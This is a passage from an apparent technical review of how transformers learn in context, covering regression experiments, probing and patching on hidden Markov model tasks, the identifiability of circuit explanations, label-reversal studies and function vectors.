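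Models trained on caps of less than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on larger caps did equally well everywhere, even on tasks nearly opposite the cap's centre. The threshold was about 135° when the outputs contained noise, but stayed near 120° for models with 2, 3 and 10 layers and for functions of only three inputs.

The generalization is surprising because a low training loss doesn't require it. The ideal Bayesian predictor for a 120° cap assigns zero probability to tasks outside the cap. For a task 175° from the centre, the closest weight vector it could pick is 55° away, which gives an error of $2-2\cos55^\circ$, or about 0.85. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The transformers had a much lower error than the Bayesian predictor.

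Still, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere of tasks in ten dimensions. Any cap wider than 90° also includes, for every task, either that task or its exact reverse. A model can therefore cover the rest of the sphere just by reversing its answer when all the example outputs change sign, which least squares does automatically.

Models trained on narrow caps outperformed least squares on tasks from their own cap when the prompt had few examples. A procedure tuned to the training tasks should do this, since it can use what those tasks have in common to make up for missing examples.

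Goddard and colleagues suggest that Hill and colleagues' models failed because every test task was at right angles to every training task. A related explanation is that the tasks in even a narrow cap together span the whole space, while no combination of tasks from A gives a task in B. According to *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025), Kwon and colleagues showed that models trained on several subspaces of tasks can generalize to any subspace in their combined span.

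### Tuned procedure or stored table?

A stored table of cases and a tuned procedure would both fail outside the training distribution, so failures there can't show which one the model uses. New tasks from inside the distribution can distinguish them, because a table can only return the tasks it contains. If $q$ hidden weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, information theory implies that a table needs at least $D^{-q/2}$ entries to reduce the average squared error to a fraction $D$ of the error from always answering zero. With 5 weights and $D=10^{-8}$, that is $10^{20}$ entries. Liu and colleagues measured an error too large for exact least squares but far too small for a table.

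Tasks that lie between two training tasks are also informative. Goddard and colleagues tested a model along the arc from one training task to another, and compared it with a memorizing predictor, which assumes that the prompt comes from one of the tasks seen in training. Such a predictor must do badly between its stored tasks. Models trained on few tasks did about as well as this predictor, and models trained on more tasks did better. (How many tasks a model needs is the subject of a later section.)

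Naim and colleagues suggest that models interpolate between stored cases, which is harder to rule out. If so, a model's error on a new task should depend on how close the nearest training tasks are. A tuned procedure should be about equally accurate throughout the training range, including in any gaps the experimenter leaves.

A tuned procedure also makes particular mistakes that researchers can predict. For example, projected least squares ignores any change to the query along B, and capped least squares recovers when the outputs are rescaled. Neither candidate has passed the tests so far. If one did, matching the model's wrong answers would be much stronger evidence than matching its right ones, because every good regression method gives the right answers but few make the same mistakes.

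## What can be established by looking inside the model?

Different algorithms can give the same answers but compute different intermediate quantities, which researchers can look for in a model's activations. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared language models' predictions with those of known algorithms, looked for the algorithms' intermediate quantities in the activations, and then changed those quantities to see whether the predictions followed.

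### A task with a hidden state

Their prompts came from hidden Markov models, which also appeared in Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account. In these models, an unseen state emits a symbol at each step, and then the process stays in that state or moves to another.

Suppose a process has two states. State X emits A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and state Y does the reverse. After each symbol, the process stays in its state with 90% probability. An observer who has seen A, A, A, B must predict the next symbol.

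A bigram predictor uses only the last symbol. After a B, it gives another B a 64% chance, because a B usually comes from state Y and the process usually stays there. The optimal predictor tracks a probability for each state, called a belief, and updates it with Bayes' rule. After three As, it assigns a 95% probability to the state having been X. The chance of a switch lowers this to 86%, and the B that follows lowers it to 61%. The optimal predictor therefore gives A a 55% chance of coming next, whereas the bigram predictor gives B the higher chance.

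The optimal predictor is given all the probabilities in advance, but a language model has to estimate them from the same sequence, which makes this an in-context learning task.

### What the predictions left open

Dai and colleagues tested 12 language models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used 75 hidden Markov models, each with four states, and varied the size of the alphabet and the randomness of the transitions and emissions. Each prompt contained only the symbols, up to 4,096 of them.

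The models' predictions mostly approached the optimal ones as the sequences grew longer, though the OLMo models got worse on long sequences. When the sequence was one symbol repeated, most models failed to keep repeating it. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training on ordinary text, and they excluded that case.

They compared the models with four kinds of algorithm that learn from the sequence:

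- Linear n-gram methods let each of the last $n$ symbols add its own contribution to the scores for the next one.
- Non-linear n-gram methods make a separate prediction for every combination of the last $n$ symbols.
- Spectral methods count pairs and triples of symbols, and use matrices built from the counts to update a belief.
- The Baum–Welch algorithm repeatedly re-estimates the hidden process's transition and emission probabilities.

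None of the algorithms matched the language models in every setting. The researchers ruled out Baum–Welch because it did well on short sequences, where the language models did not. This argument is weaker than it looks, because they told Baum–Welch the number of hidden states but didn't tell the language models. Dai and colleagues showed that transformers can implement all three remaining kinds of algorithm, so this didn't rule any of them out either.

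The example suggests why these methods are hard to distinguish by their predictions alone. Whatever came before A, A, A, B, the optimal predicted probability of another A is between 51% and 56%. A predictor that uses only the last four symbols can therefore give nearly the same predictions as one that uses the whole sequence.

The researchers also looked inside a one-layer transformer they had trained on a single hidden Markov model. It could memorize the probabilities in training, so this was not in-context learning. Its attention went mostly to the last six or so symbols. Its outputs matched the non-linear n-gram table almost perfectly, but the residual stream after the attention layer fitted the linear features much better. So attention apparently collected the recent symbols separately, and the MLP then combined them. The outputs alone would not have shown these two stages.

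### A probe and three patches

For the language models, Dai and colleagues fitted linear probes to only part of the activations. At each layer they kept the first few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, hoping to leave out information that is present but plays no role. Large variation only suggests that the model uses a direction, so they also changed the activations and observed the output.

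The researchers used 1,024 pairs of sequences, chosen so that the most likely value of the algorithm's belief or forecast differed between the two sequences in each pair. For each pair, they ran the model on the first sequence and altered its activations at one layer and one position, using activations from a run on the second. This patch succeeded if the model's top prediction became the one implied by the second sequence.

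The three patches differ in how much they change. For example, suppose the activations consist of three numbers, the third of which hardly varies, and the probe computes 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second.

| | Activations | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| First run | (1, −0.5, 0.1) | 0.2 |
| Second run | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| First run after a full patch | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| First run after a principal-component patch | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.7 |
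| First run after a probe-inverse patch | (1.3, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 |

The full patch copies everything, so it could succeed because of information unrelated to the algorithm. The principal-component patch copies only the directions available to the probe. The probe-inverse patch is the strictest, because it makes the smallest change that makes the probe's output match its output on the second run.

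### Readable but unused

Dai and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and kept only eight principal components. They concentrated on two settings. In the first, the hidden state rarely changed and the symbols were noisy, so a good prediction had to combine many of them. In the second, the last symbol nearly identified the hidden state, so a bigram predictor was close to optimal.

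All three patches could steer the model in both settings. In the noisy setting, however, all of them, even the full patch, failed in the first three layers, where the probe could already read the optimal belief.

Similarly, probes easily decoded the bigram forecast in both settings, but patching it had essentially no effect in the noisy setting. In the second setting, patching it worked almost as well as patching the optimal belief.

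A quantity can therefore be readable from the activations without driving the prediction. This matters for the many probing studies from 2016 to 2019 that, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts, catalogued a wide range of information present in activations. The bigram case also shows how easily a probe can succeed. Within one hidden Markov model, the bigram forecast depends almost entirely on the last symbol, and the network's activations at that position will contain that symbol whether or not the network computes a forecast from it.

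The patches in the early layers may have failed because each changed only one position, and later layers can gather the history again from the earlier positions, which still hold the first sequence. Dai and colleagues also tried leaving the last position alone and patching several positions before it at once. With noisy symbols, patching the preceding four to six positions was often enough to carry over the second sequence's belief, particularly in later layers. So the early copy of the belief at the last position didn't determine the prediction, but the early layers may still do necessary work at other positions.

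In OLMo-2-1B, the probe again read the optimal belief well, but every patch failed, including the full one. A full patch after the last layer makes the model give the answer it would have given to the second sequence. If that answer disagrees with the optimal belief, the model's own predictions do not follow the belief, and a weak patch can't explain the failure. This fits OLMo's poor performance on the task, even though its activations contained the information for better predictions.

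### Does the model use a finite window?

Of the n-gram and spectral quantities, linear n-gram forecasts, which are based on the last four symbols, were the most effective to patch. Their effect was clearly stronger than that of bigram or spectral forecasts in the noisy setting, while all three had strong effects in the other setting. The predictions followed the same pattern in the noisy setting, where the language model's performance converged with that of the linear n-gram method by the 64th symbol, while the other two methods still lagged at the 4,096th.

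Dai and colleagues conclude that language models don't perform optimal inference on these sequences. They think the models use a process resembling gradient descent to learn an approximation from a finite window of recent symbols, even when a longer history would give better predictions.

The patches support this claim less directly than they seem to, though it may be right. The researchers patched the n-gram method's forecast, which is its output rather than an earlier step, and then measured success by agreement with that forecast. An algorithm whose forecasts resemble the model's will tend to do well on this test, however the model computes its own.

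The weights that an n-gram method learns from the sequence would be a better target for patching. Probes could recover them fairly well, best in the early and late layers, but the reported patches change beliefs and forecasts, not these weights. Akyürek and colleagues' probes for regression weights likewise showed what could be read from the model. Patching in the optimal belief also steered Qwen in both settings, so the results don't clearly show whether it uses a finite window or tracks beliefs approximately.

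The paper lists some limits. The sequences were artificial and used small alphabets, the linear probes may miss information stored non-linearly, and the analysis covered whole layers instead of circuits. Repeating the probing and the full patches of the optimal belief on Qwen-3-4B gave very similar results.

### Several explanations of one small network

Even perfect patching results can fit more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, a term from statistics that here means the evidence allows only one explanation.

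Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to try every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each of these circuits had, on average, about 536 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates.

A neuron's activations can be consistent with two different labels. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so it outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible cases. It computes OR if everything above 0.5 counts as "true", and AND if the cut-off is 1.5.

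Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate values. They tested the matches with a form of patching, in which swapping a value between runs had to change the network's output exactly as it changed the algorithm's. Both algorithms passed, and the search found 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

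The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Considering only the simplest circuits still left more than one candidate. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after about four gates.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so many descriptions may fit because there is so little to fit. The result for several gates partly supports this objection. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but the part they searched was again tiny. They accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but say someone would have to show why.

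### Two procedures for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a clearer case of two networks that give the same answers by different procedures. The task was modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1. The researchers used a 59-hour clock.

Networks trained on this task often place the numbers around a circle. In the procedure called Clock, the network adds the angles of the two numbers and gets the answer from the resulting angle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 plus 3 is 13, which is the same position as 1.

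In the Pizza procedure, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the line through the centre that joins the point halfway between 12 and 1 to the point halfway between 6 and 7. The midpoint of 8 and 5, which also add up to 1 on a clock, lies on the same line. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the midpoint's line.

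Pizza has a weakness. The midpoint of 8 and 5 is well away from the centre, at 0.71 of the radius, but that of 10 and 3 is only at 0.26. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre itself, which is on every line. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

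Both scores are highest at the right answer unless the extra factor is zero. With 59 numbers, the factor is never exactly zero, because no two positions are exactly opposite when an odd number of them are evenly spaced around a circle. Real networks also use several circles with different spacings, so when the factor is close to zero on one circle, it can be larger on another.

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that both reached perfect accuracy. A standard one-layer transformer used the Clock algorithm, and a version with its attention held constant used the Pizza algorithm. Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes easier, whereas Pizza only has to take absolute values.

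The networks gave the same answers from different scores. On single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Someone who could see the scores could therefore tell a good deal about how a network computed its answers from the outputs alone.

The researchers also edited the networks by removing all but one circle. According to the formulas, a Pizza network should then fail when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, but the distance between them shouldn't affect a Clock network. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero at particular distances, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

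A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), disputes how different the two procedures are. It argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and the network combines the groups. Once the numbers are put in a suitable order, the Pizza neurons look just like simpler neurons.

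Both papers can be right, because Clock and Pizza differ in how they process a single circle, while the later paper describes how the network combines its circles. The different methods of computing least squares are related in the same way.

### When do two models share an explanation?

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to compare two models without first working out what either does. They define an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, and call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

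No one can list every such network, so their test uses samples. They make variants of each model by changing components that play no part in the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. The score is 0 if the model's own variant is always more similar, and 1 if each is more similar equally often, in which case the two models count as equivalent.

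Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10, and made 100 transformers for each one. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting network with a duplicate-finding one averaged 0.01. So the score seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are, as well as whether they are the same.

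They then tested language models on sentences such as "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Ann". Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers aren't sure why.

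In principle, the same test could compare a trained regression transformer with one built to take gradient steps. But to use it, researchers must already know which components matter for the task. A high score also doesn't identify the shared algorithm unless someone already understands one of the two models.

### What edits can rule out

Researchers can make progress without a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to predict and control the model's behaviour. If two explanations make the same predictions for every input and edit that researchers care about, it may not matter which one they use. If the predictions differ, an experiment can rule out at least one of the explanations, as removing the circles ruled out Clock in one of the networks.

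The running regression example allows a similar experiment. One model might get 6 by least squares, which divides by the sum of squares, 5. Another might get 6 from a single gradient step, which never uses the 5. A probe might find the 5 in both models, since the 5 can be computed from the inputs. But if a researcher changes the 5 to a 10 inside each model, the first should answer 3 and the second should still answer 6.

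A prediction like this is more convincing if the researcher makes it before the edit and tests it on new prompts. Anyone who tries hundreds of ways to match an algorithm to a network will probably find one that fits the data already collected. Edits can also mislead. Méloux and colleagues mention a debate about patches that misrepresent how the network usually works by activating pathways that are normally dormant. Copying values from real runs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a patch can still combine those values with activations that never occur alongside them.

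For a claim that a model runs a particular algorithm, the main kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest:

1. The model's answers match the algorithm's on prompts like those in training.
2. A probe can read one of the algorithm's intermediate quantities from the activations.
3. The model makes the algorithm's characteristic mistakes on unfamiliar prompts. This excludes many rivals, but not those that compute the same function.
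4. Removing the components that supposedly carry out the algorithm harms the task much more than removing others.
5. Patching an intermediate quantity changes the answer as the algorithm implies. This is strongest when the patch changes little else and the quantity is not simply the finished answer.
6. The researcher correctly predicts the effect of a new edit about which the rival algorithms disagree.

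## How do large language models learn from examples in the prompt?

The regression models in earlier sections trained on the same kind of prompts they were tested on, whereas language models train on ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that evidence for gradient descent in the regression models gives little reason to think that language models use it too.

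The examples may also show a language model which task to do, when it already knows how to do it. Suppose a prompt labels "I hate this movie" as negative and "This film is great" as positive, and then asks about "I like this movie". The model could learn from the two examples how to sort reviews, or it could already know how and use them only to find out that the user wants a sentiment label. It would answer "positive" in both cases, so researchers changed the labels to tell them apart.

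### Random, reversed and invented labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the label of every example with one picked at random from the task's labels. They tested six language models, with up to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets, normally with 16 examples per prompt. Scores fell by at most about 5 percentage points in nearly all cases, and the average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-J kept 97% of its gain from examples on multiple-choice questions even when every label was wrong, though it did much worse with wrong labels on classification.

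Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the labels directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show the model which labels are possible, what kind of text the inputs are and how to format the answer. One weakness is that several models were hardly better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much.

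In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead, marking good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive". They scored the answers by the usual labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%. Small models barely changed their answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer, so it followed the examples most of the time. The GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell no lower than about 50%.

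A third option is to use labels that mean nothing. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, did this to separate two abilities. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task and applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. If a model only recognizes tasks, its prediction depends on the example inputs and on the labels, but not on which label belongs to which input:

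$$p(y\mid x,\{(x_i,y_i)\})=p(y\mid x,\{x_i\},\{y_i\}).$$

With random labels, a model can rely only on task recognition. To test task learning, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, changed the assignment in each prompt, and removed all instructions.

With random labels, scores stayed about the same at every model size and number of examples. Even a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points. With meaningless labels, small models did poorly, but large models improved as they saw more examples. With 16 of these examples, OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 model scored as well as they did with correct, ordinary labels.

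The largest GPT-3 model could learn new labels but not reverse familiar ones. This makes sense if the examples have to outweigh what the model already expects. In the Bayesian example from the first section, ten examples shifted the odds by a factor of about a thousand. A model that starts out 1,000 times as confident in the usual meaning of "positive" as in the reversed one would need all ten to become undecided. A new label such as "7" has no usual meaning to outweigh, so a single example is enough to make the model favor one meaning.

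Even when a model learns new labels, it may be learning less than it seems. A model that already distinguishes good reviews from bad ones only has to find out that "7" stands for the good ones. Pan and colleagues accept that models might map new patterns back to concepts from training, and say that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Wei and colleagues ran a harder test, in which large enough models performed linear classification with meaningless labels. The model has to find the rule in the prompt in this test, because no familiar concept separates the two groups of numbers.

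The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities during training and found that they compete. In-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

### Newer models and later training

Further training also affects how a model learns from examples. Wei and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM that was further trained to follow instructions. With reversed labels, the original PaLM scored as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM never fell below guessing. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM on meaningless labels, by 9.6% for the smallest model. Instruction tuning had made the model better at learning new labels, but the model also relied more on the usual meanings of familiar ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*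 (2023) reports that fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the label reversal on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and concluded that examples can't override the meanings of labels in models of this size. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate would be zero for any model, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.

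Krishna Kumar's accuracy figures are more informative. With eight reversed examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 92.5% to 47.4% on one set of film reviews and from 93.7% to 48.4% on another. Much like GPT-3, the model had lost the labels' usual meaning without adopting the new one. But eight examples is few compared with the 16 for each label that Wei and colleagues used, and Llama's accuracy was still falling as Krishna Kumar added examples.

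*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports better results for small models. All the models it tested, some with little more than a billion parameters, learned tasks with reversed labels. They included state-space models, which summarize the text so far in a running state instead of using attention, and hybrids of state-space models and transformers. The models with attention gained most from extra examples, but learning reversed labels evidently doesn't require a transformer.

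Models can also fail when all the examples have the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families eight examples labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell abruptly, from 42% with seven "cat" labels to zero with eight.

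Liu then used five nonsense words as labels, such as "foo" and "vex". The models gave these words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu takes this as evidence against Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account, but that conclusion is doubtful because a Bayesian would expect a ninth nonsense label after eight in a row. The result does show that the labels in the prompt strongly limit a model's likely answers, as Min and colleagues had suggested.

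The content of the examples can also matter a great deal. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories with written definitions. When they gave each category name another category's definition, Mistral-7B mostly ignored the change. On news reports of protests, it followed the new definitions 11% of the time and the original ones 56% of the time.

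Examples had more influence. Mishra and colleagues selected the training texts most similar to the one the model had to classify and put them in the prompt with their labels. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, this raised Mistral's score (an average of precision and recall) from 0.55 to 0.77. When they swapped two labels among the selected examples, the predictions moved towards the swapped labels. Randomly chosen examples made the scores worse.

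On the two tasks where similar examples helped most, taking the most common label among those examples, without any language model, recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement. The language model may be doing something similar, since a loosely matching induction head also finds similar examples and copies their labels. But the comparison covers only outputs, so it can't establish whether the model works this way.

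### Is in-context learning a form of fine-tuning?

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known claim that real language models use gradient descent. It proposes that the examples in a prompt act like temporary fine-tuning of the model.

Their argument starts from how gradient descent changes a linear layer with weights $W_0$. Each training input $x_i$ contributes an error signal $e_i$, which includes the learning rate, and the total change is $\Delta W=\sum_i e_ix_i^\top$. Applied to a new input $x$, the layer gives

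$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,x=W_0x+\sum_i e_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

The sum on the right has the form of linear attention, with the errors as values and the training inputs as keys.

Dai, Sun and colleagues then read the equation in the other direction. They dropped the softmax from an attention head and split its output into two parts. One part, $W_{\text{ZSL}}\,q$, is what the head would compute without examples, where $q$ is its query vector. The other comes from the example tokens $x'_i$:

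$$\Bigl(W_{\text{ZSL}}+\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top\Bigr)q .$$

Here $W_V$ and $W_K$ are the head's value and key matrices. The sum acts like a change to $W_{\text{ZSL}}$, so the paper calls the values $W_Vx'_i$ "meta-gradients".

The difficulty is in that last step, because nothing in the algebra makes $W_Vx'_i$ behave like $e_i$. In real fine-tuning, $e_i$ measures an error and shrinks to zero once the model gets the example right. The equation, however, holds even if $W_V$ is random or the examples are gibberish. In their regression models, von Oswald and colleagues did find that the values corresponded to errors on the examples, and they checked this against trained weights.

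The claim therefore depends on experiments. Dai, Sun and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in two GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, with one step per example. Of the questions that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. The changes that the two methods made to the attention layers' output had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0.

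The overlap in correct answers is limited evidence, because two good methods will often agree. On the film reviews in SST-2, the smaller model got 92.7% of all questions right with examples in the prompt, and 91.8% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected. Fine-tuning reached only 73.9%, slightly above the 70.5% that the model scored without examples. If in-context learning were this kind of fine-tuning, it probably would not do so much better.

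Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a problem with the similarity scores too. Dai, Sun and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before measuring the changes. Suppose the original output $z$ has length 1, and two unrelated changes $r$ and $r'$ are at right angles to $z$ and to each other, each with a squared length of 3. The new outputs $z+r$ and $z+r'$ then have length 2. After scaling, the measured changes are

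$$\frac{z+r}{2}-z=\frac{r-z}{2},\qquad \frac{z+r'}{2}-z=\frac{r'-z}{2}.$$

Both now contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is $1/4$ even though the original changes had nothing in common. That is higher than both averages reported for in-context learning and fine-tuning.

Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling and repeated the comparison with an untrained model, which can't learn in context. Across five datasets, the similarity averaged about 0.09 for both models. A second measure, based on changes in attention weights, was about 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one, but most of that gap came from one dataset.

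Deutch and colleagues also describe a more basic mismatch between in-context learning and fine-tuning. During a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in fine-tuning the change to a layer depends on gradients from later layers. When they designed a version of gradient descent that updates each layer without information from later ones, the average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still a weak match.

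### Order and number of examples

Shen and colleagues tested the claim on LLaMa-7B with up to eight examples. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples averages over them, so their order makes no difference, but LLaMa's predictions changed when the examples in the prompt were shuffled. Some versions of gradient descent process examples one at a time, so order does affect them. Even so, LLaMa's predictions from prompted examples varied significantly more than those of models fine-tuned this way.

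When the ten most probable next tokens were compared, two prompts with the same examples in a different order agreed more with each other than either did with a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. With eight examples, its accuracy was 42% on a news-topic task and 49% on SST-2. With 512 examples, it reached 69% and 75%, about what in-context learning achieved with a handful.

These results are strong evidence against Dai, Sun and colleagues' claim that the prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model. They are weaker evidence against the narrower idea from the regression studies that a transformer runs gradient descent on a small model encoded in its activations. Shen and colleagues tried to test this idea by fine-tuning the value matrix of a single layer, but they couldn't search every part of the network that might act as the small model. They also trained for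 200 passes through the examples, whereas a forward pass can perform only a few steps of gradient descent.

Their argument from sparsity is weaker. They note that the query and key matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMa's size, while LLaMa's own weights are much less sparse. But rotating the vectors in the residual stream, and adjusting the weight matrices to match, would give an equivalent construction with very few zeros. Sparsity therefore doesn't distinguish the construction from LLaMa's weights.

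### A weight change that exists for every context

Dherin and colleagues (2025) offer a different comparison between context and training, in which the context acts like a low-rank change to the model's weights. The core of the idea needs only a few lines of algebra. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output at the query without any context, and $a_C$ its output with context $C$. The next layer is an MLP that begins by multiplying by a matrix $W$. Leaving aside the residual connection, define

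$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

Since $a^\top a=\|a\|^2$, it follows that

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a=Wa+W(a_C-a)=Wa_C .$$

The MLP with changed weights and no context gives exactly the same output as the original MLP with context. The weight change has rank 1 because it is the product of one column and one row.

For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $a=(1,0)$ and $a_C=(1,2)$. Then $\Delta W$ has a 2 in the lower left corner and zeros elsewhere, and $(W+\Delta W)\,a$ is $(1,2)$, as required.

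This identity is exact and doesn't require linear attention, but it shows only that a matrix can turn one vector into another. It holds for any context, even a string of random letters, and for a network with random weights, so it isn't evidence that a model learns.

The weight change $\Delta W$ also depends on $a$, and so on the query. Different queries with the same examples generally need different changes, so $\Delta W$ isn't a learned state that the model could apply to new questions. To turn the identity into a claim about learning, researchers would need evidence about the particular changes that occur. They might show that a change computed from one query also improves the answers to other queries from the same task, that it does so only when the example labels are correct, and that it stabilizes as examples are added.

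### Function vectors

A more successful way to look for a learned state is to extract it and put it into another run. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2023) did this with vectors that they call task vectors and function vectors respectively. For a task such as giving the opposite of a word, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Give the model many prompts with examples such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", each ending in a new word and a colon.
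2. At the final colon, record the outputs of a small set of attention heads. Choose heads that strongly affect the right answer when the experimenter intervenes on them.
3. Average each head's output over the prompts, and add the averages together.
4. Give the model a word such as "big" with no examples, and add the vector to the residual stream at the colon in one of the middle layers.

With the vector added, the model tends to answer "small", even though nothing in the prompt calls for an opposite. Hendel and colleagues used a variant that takes the residual stream at the last position instead of the outputs of selected heads. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) describe such vectors as making the model as accurate on prompts without examples as it is on prompts with them.

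This result is much more direct evidence than a comparison with fine-tuning. Because the vector is an average over many query words, it carries information about the task rather than just a finished answer such as "cold". The model then applies that information to a new word. In the regression example from the first section, this is like copying the slope from one run to another and getting the right answer for a new query.

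But the vector doesn't explain how the model worked out the task. Language models learn about opposites from ordinary text, so the vector could be little more than a pointer to an ability they already have. That would make it good evidence for task recognition. To show task learning, researchers would need a vector from prompts that follow an invented rule, one the model couldn't replace with a familiar concept.

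Yin and Steinhardt (2025) separately removed induction heads and the heads that carry function vectors, and found that accuracy on tasks with a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads. The 2026 study of depth growth and looping mentioned earlier found the same in three other models. However, Yang and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt as finding a strong overlap between the two kinds of head. If a head belongs to both, removing it doesn't show which of its roles mattered, so a fair comparison has to treat shared heads separately.

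### Heads for recognizing and heads for choosing

Yang and colleagues tried to locate task recognition and task learning in specific attention heads. They studied six open models from the Llama 3, Qwen and Yi families, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, and mostly used classification tasks with eight examples in the prompt.

The model scores each possible next token by how well the final residual stream matches that token's readout vector. Yang and colleagues' recognition score measures how much of a head's output lies in the space spanned by the readout vectors of the task's labels. Their learning score is how far the head's output favours the right label over the wrong ones, divided by the recognition score.

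Suppose the readout vectors for "positive" and "negative" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the right answer is "positive". A head that adds (3, 3, 0) has a recognition score of about 4.2, but its learning score is 0 because it raises both labels equally. A head that adds (1, −1, 0) raises the right label and lowers the wrong one, and its recognition and learning scores are both about 1.4.

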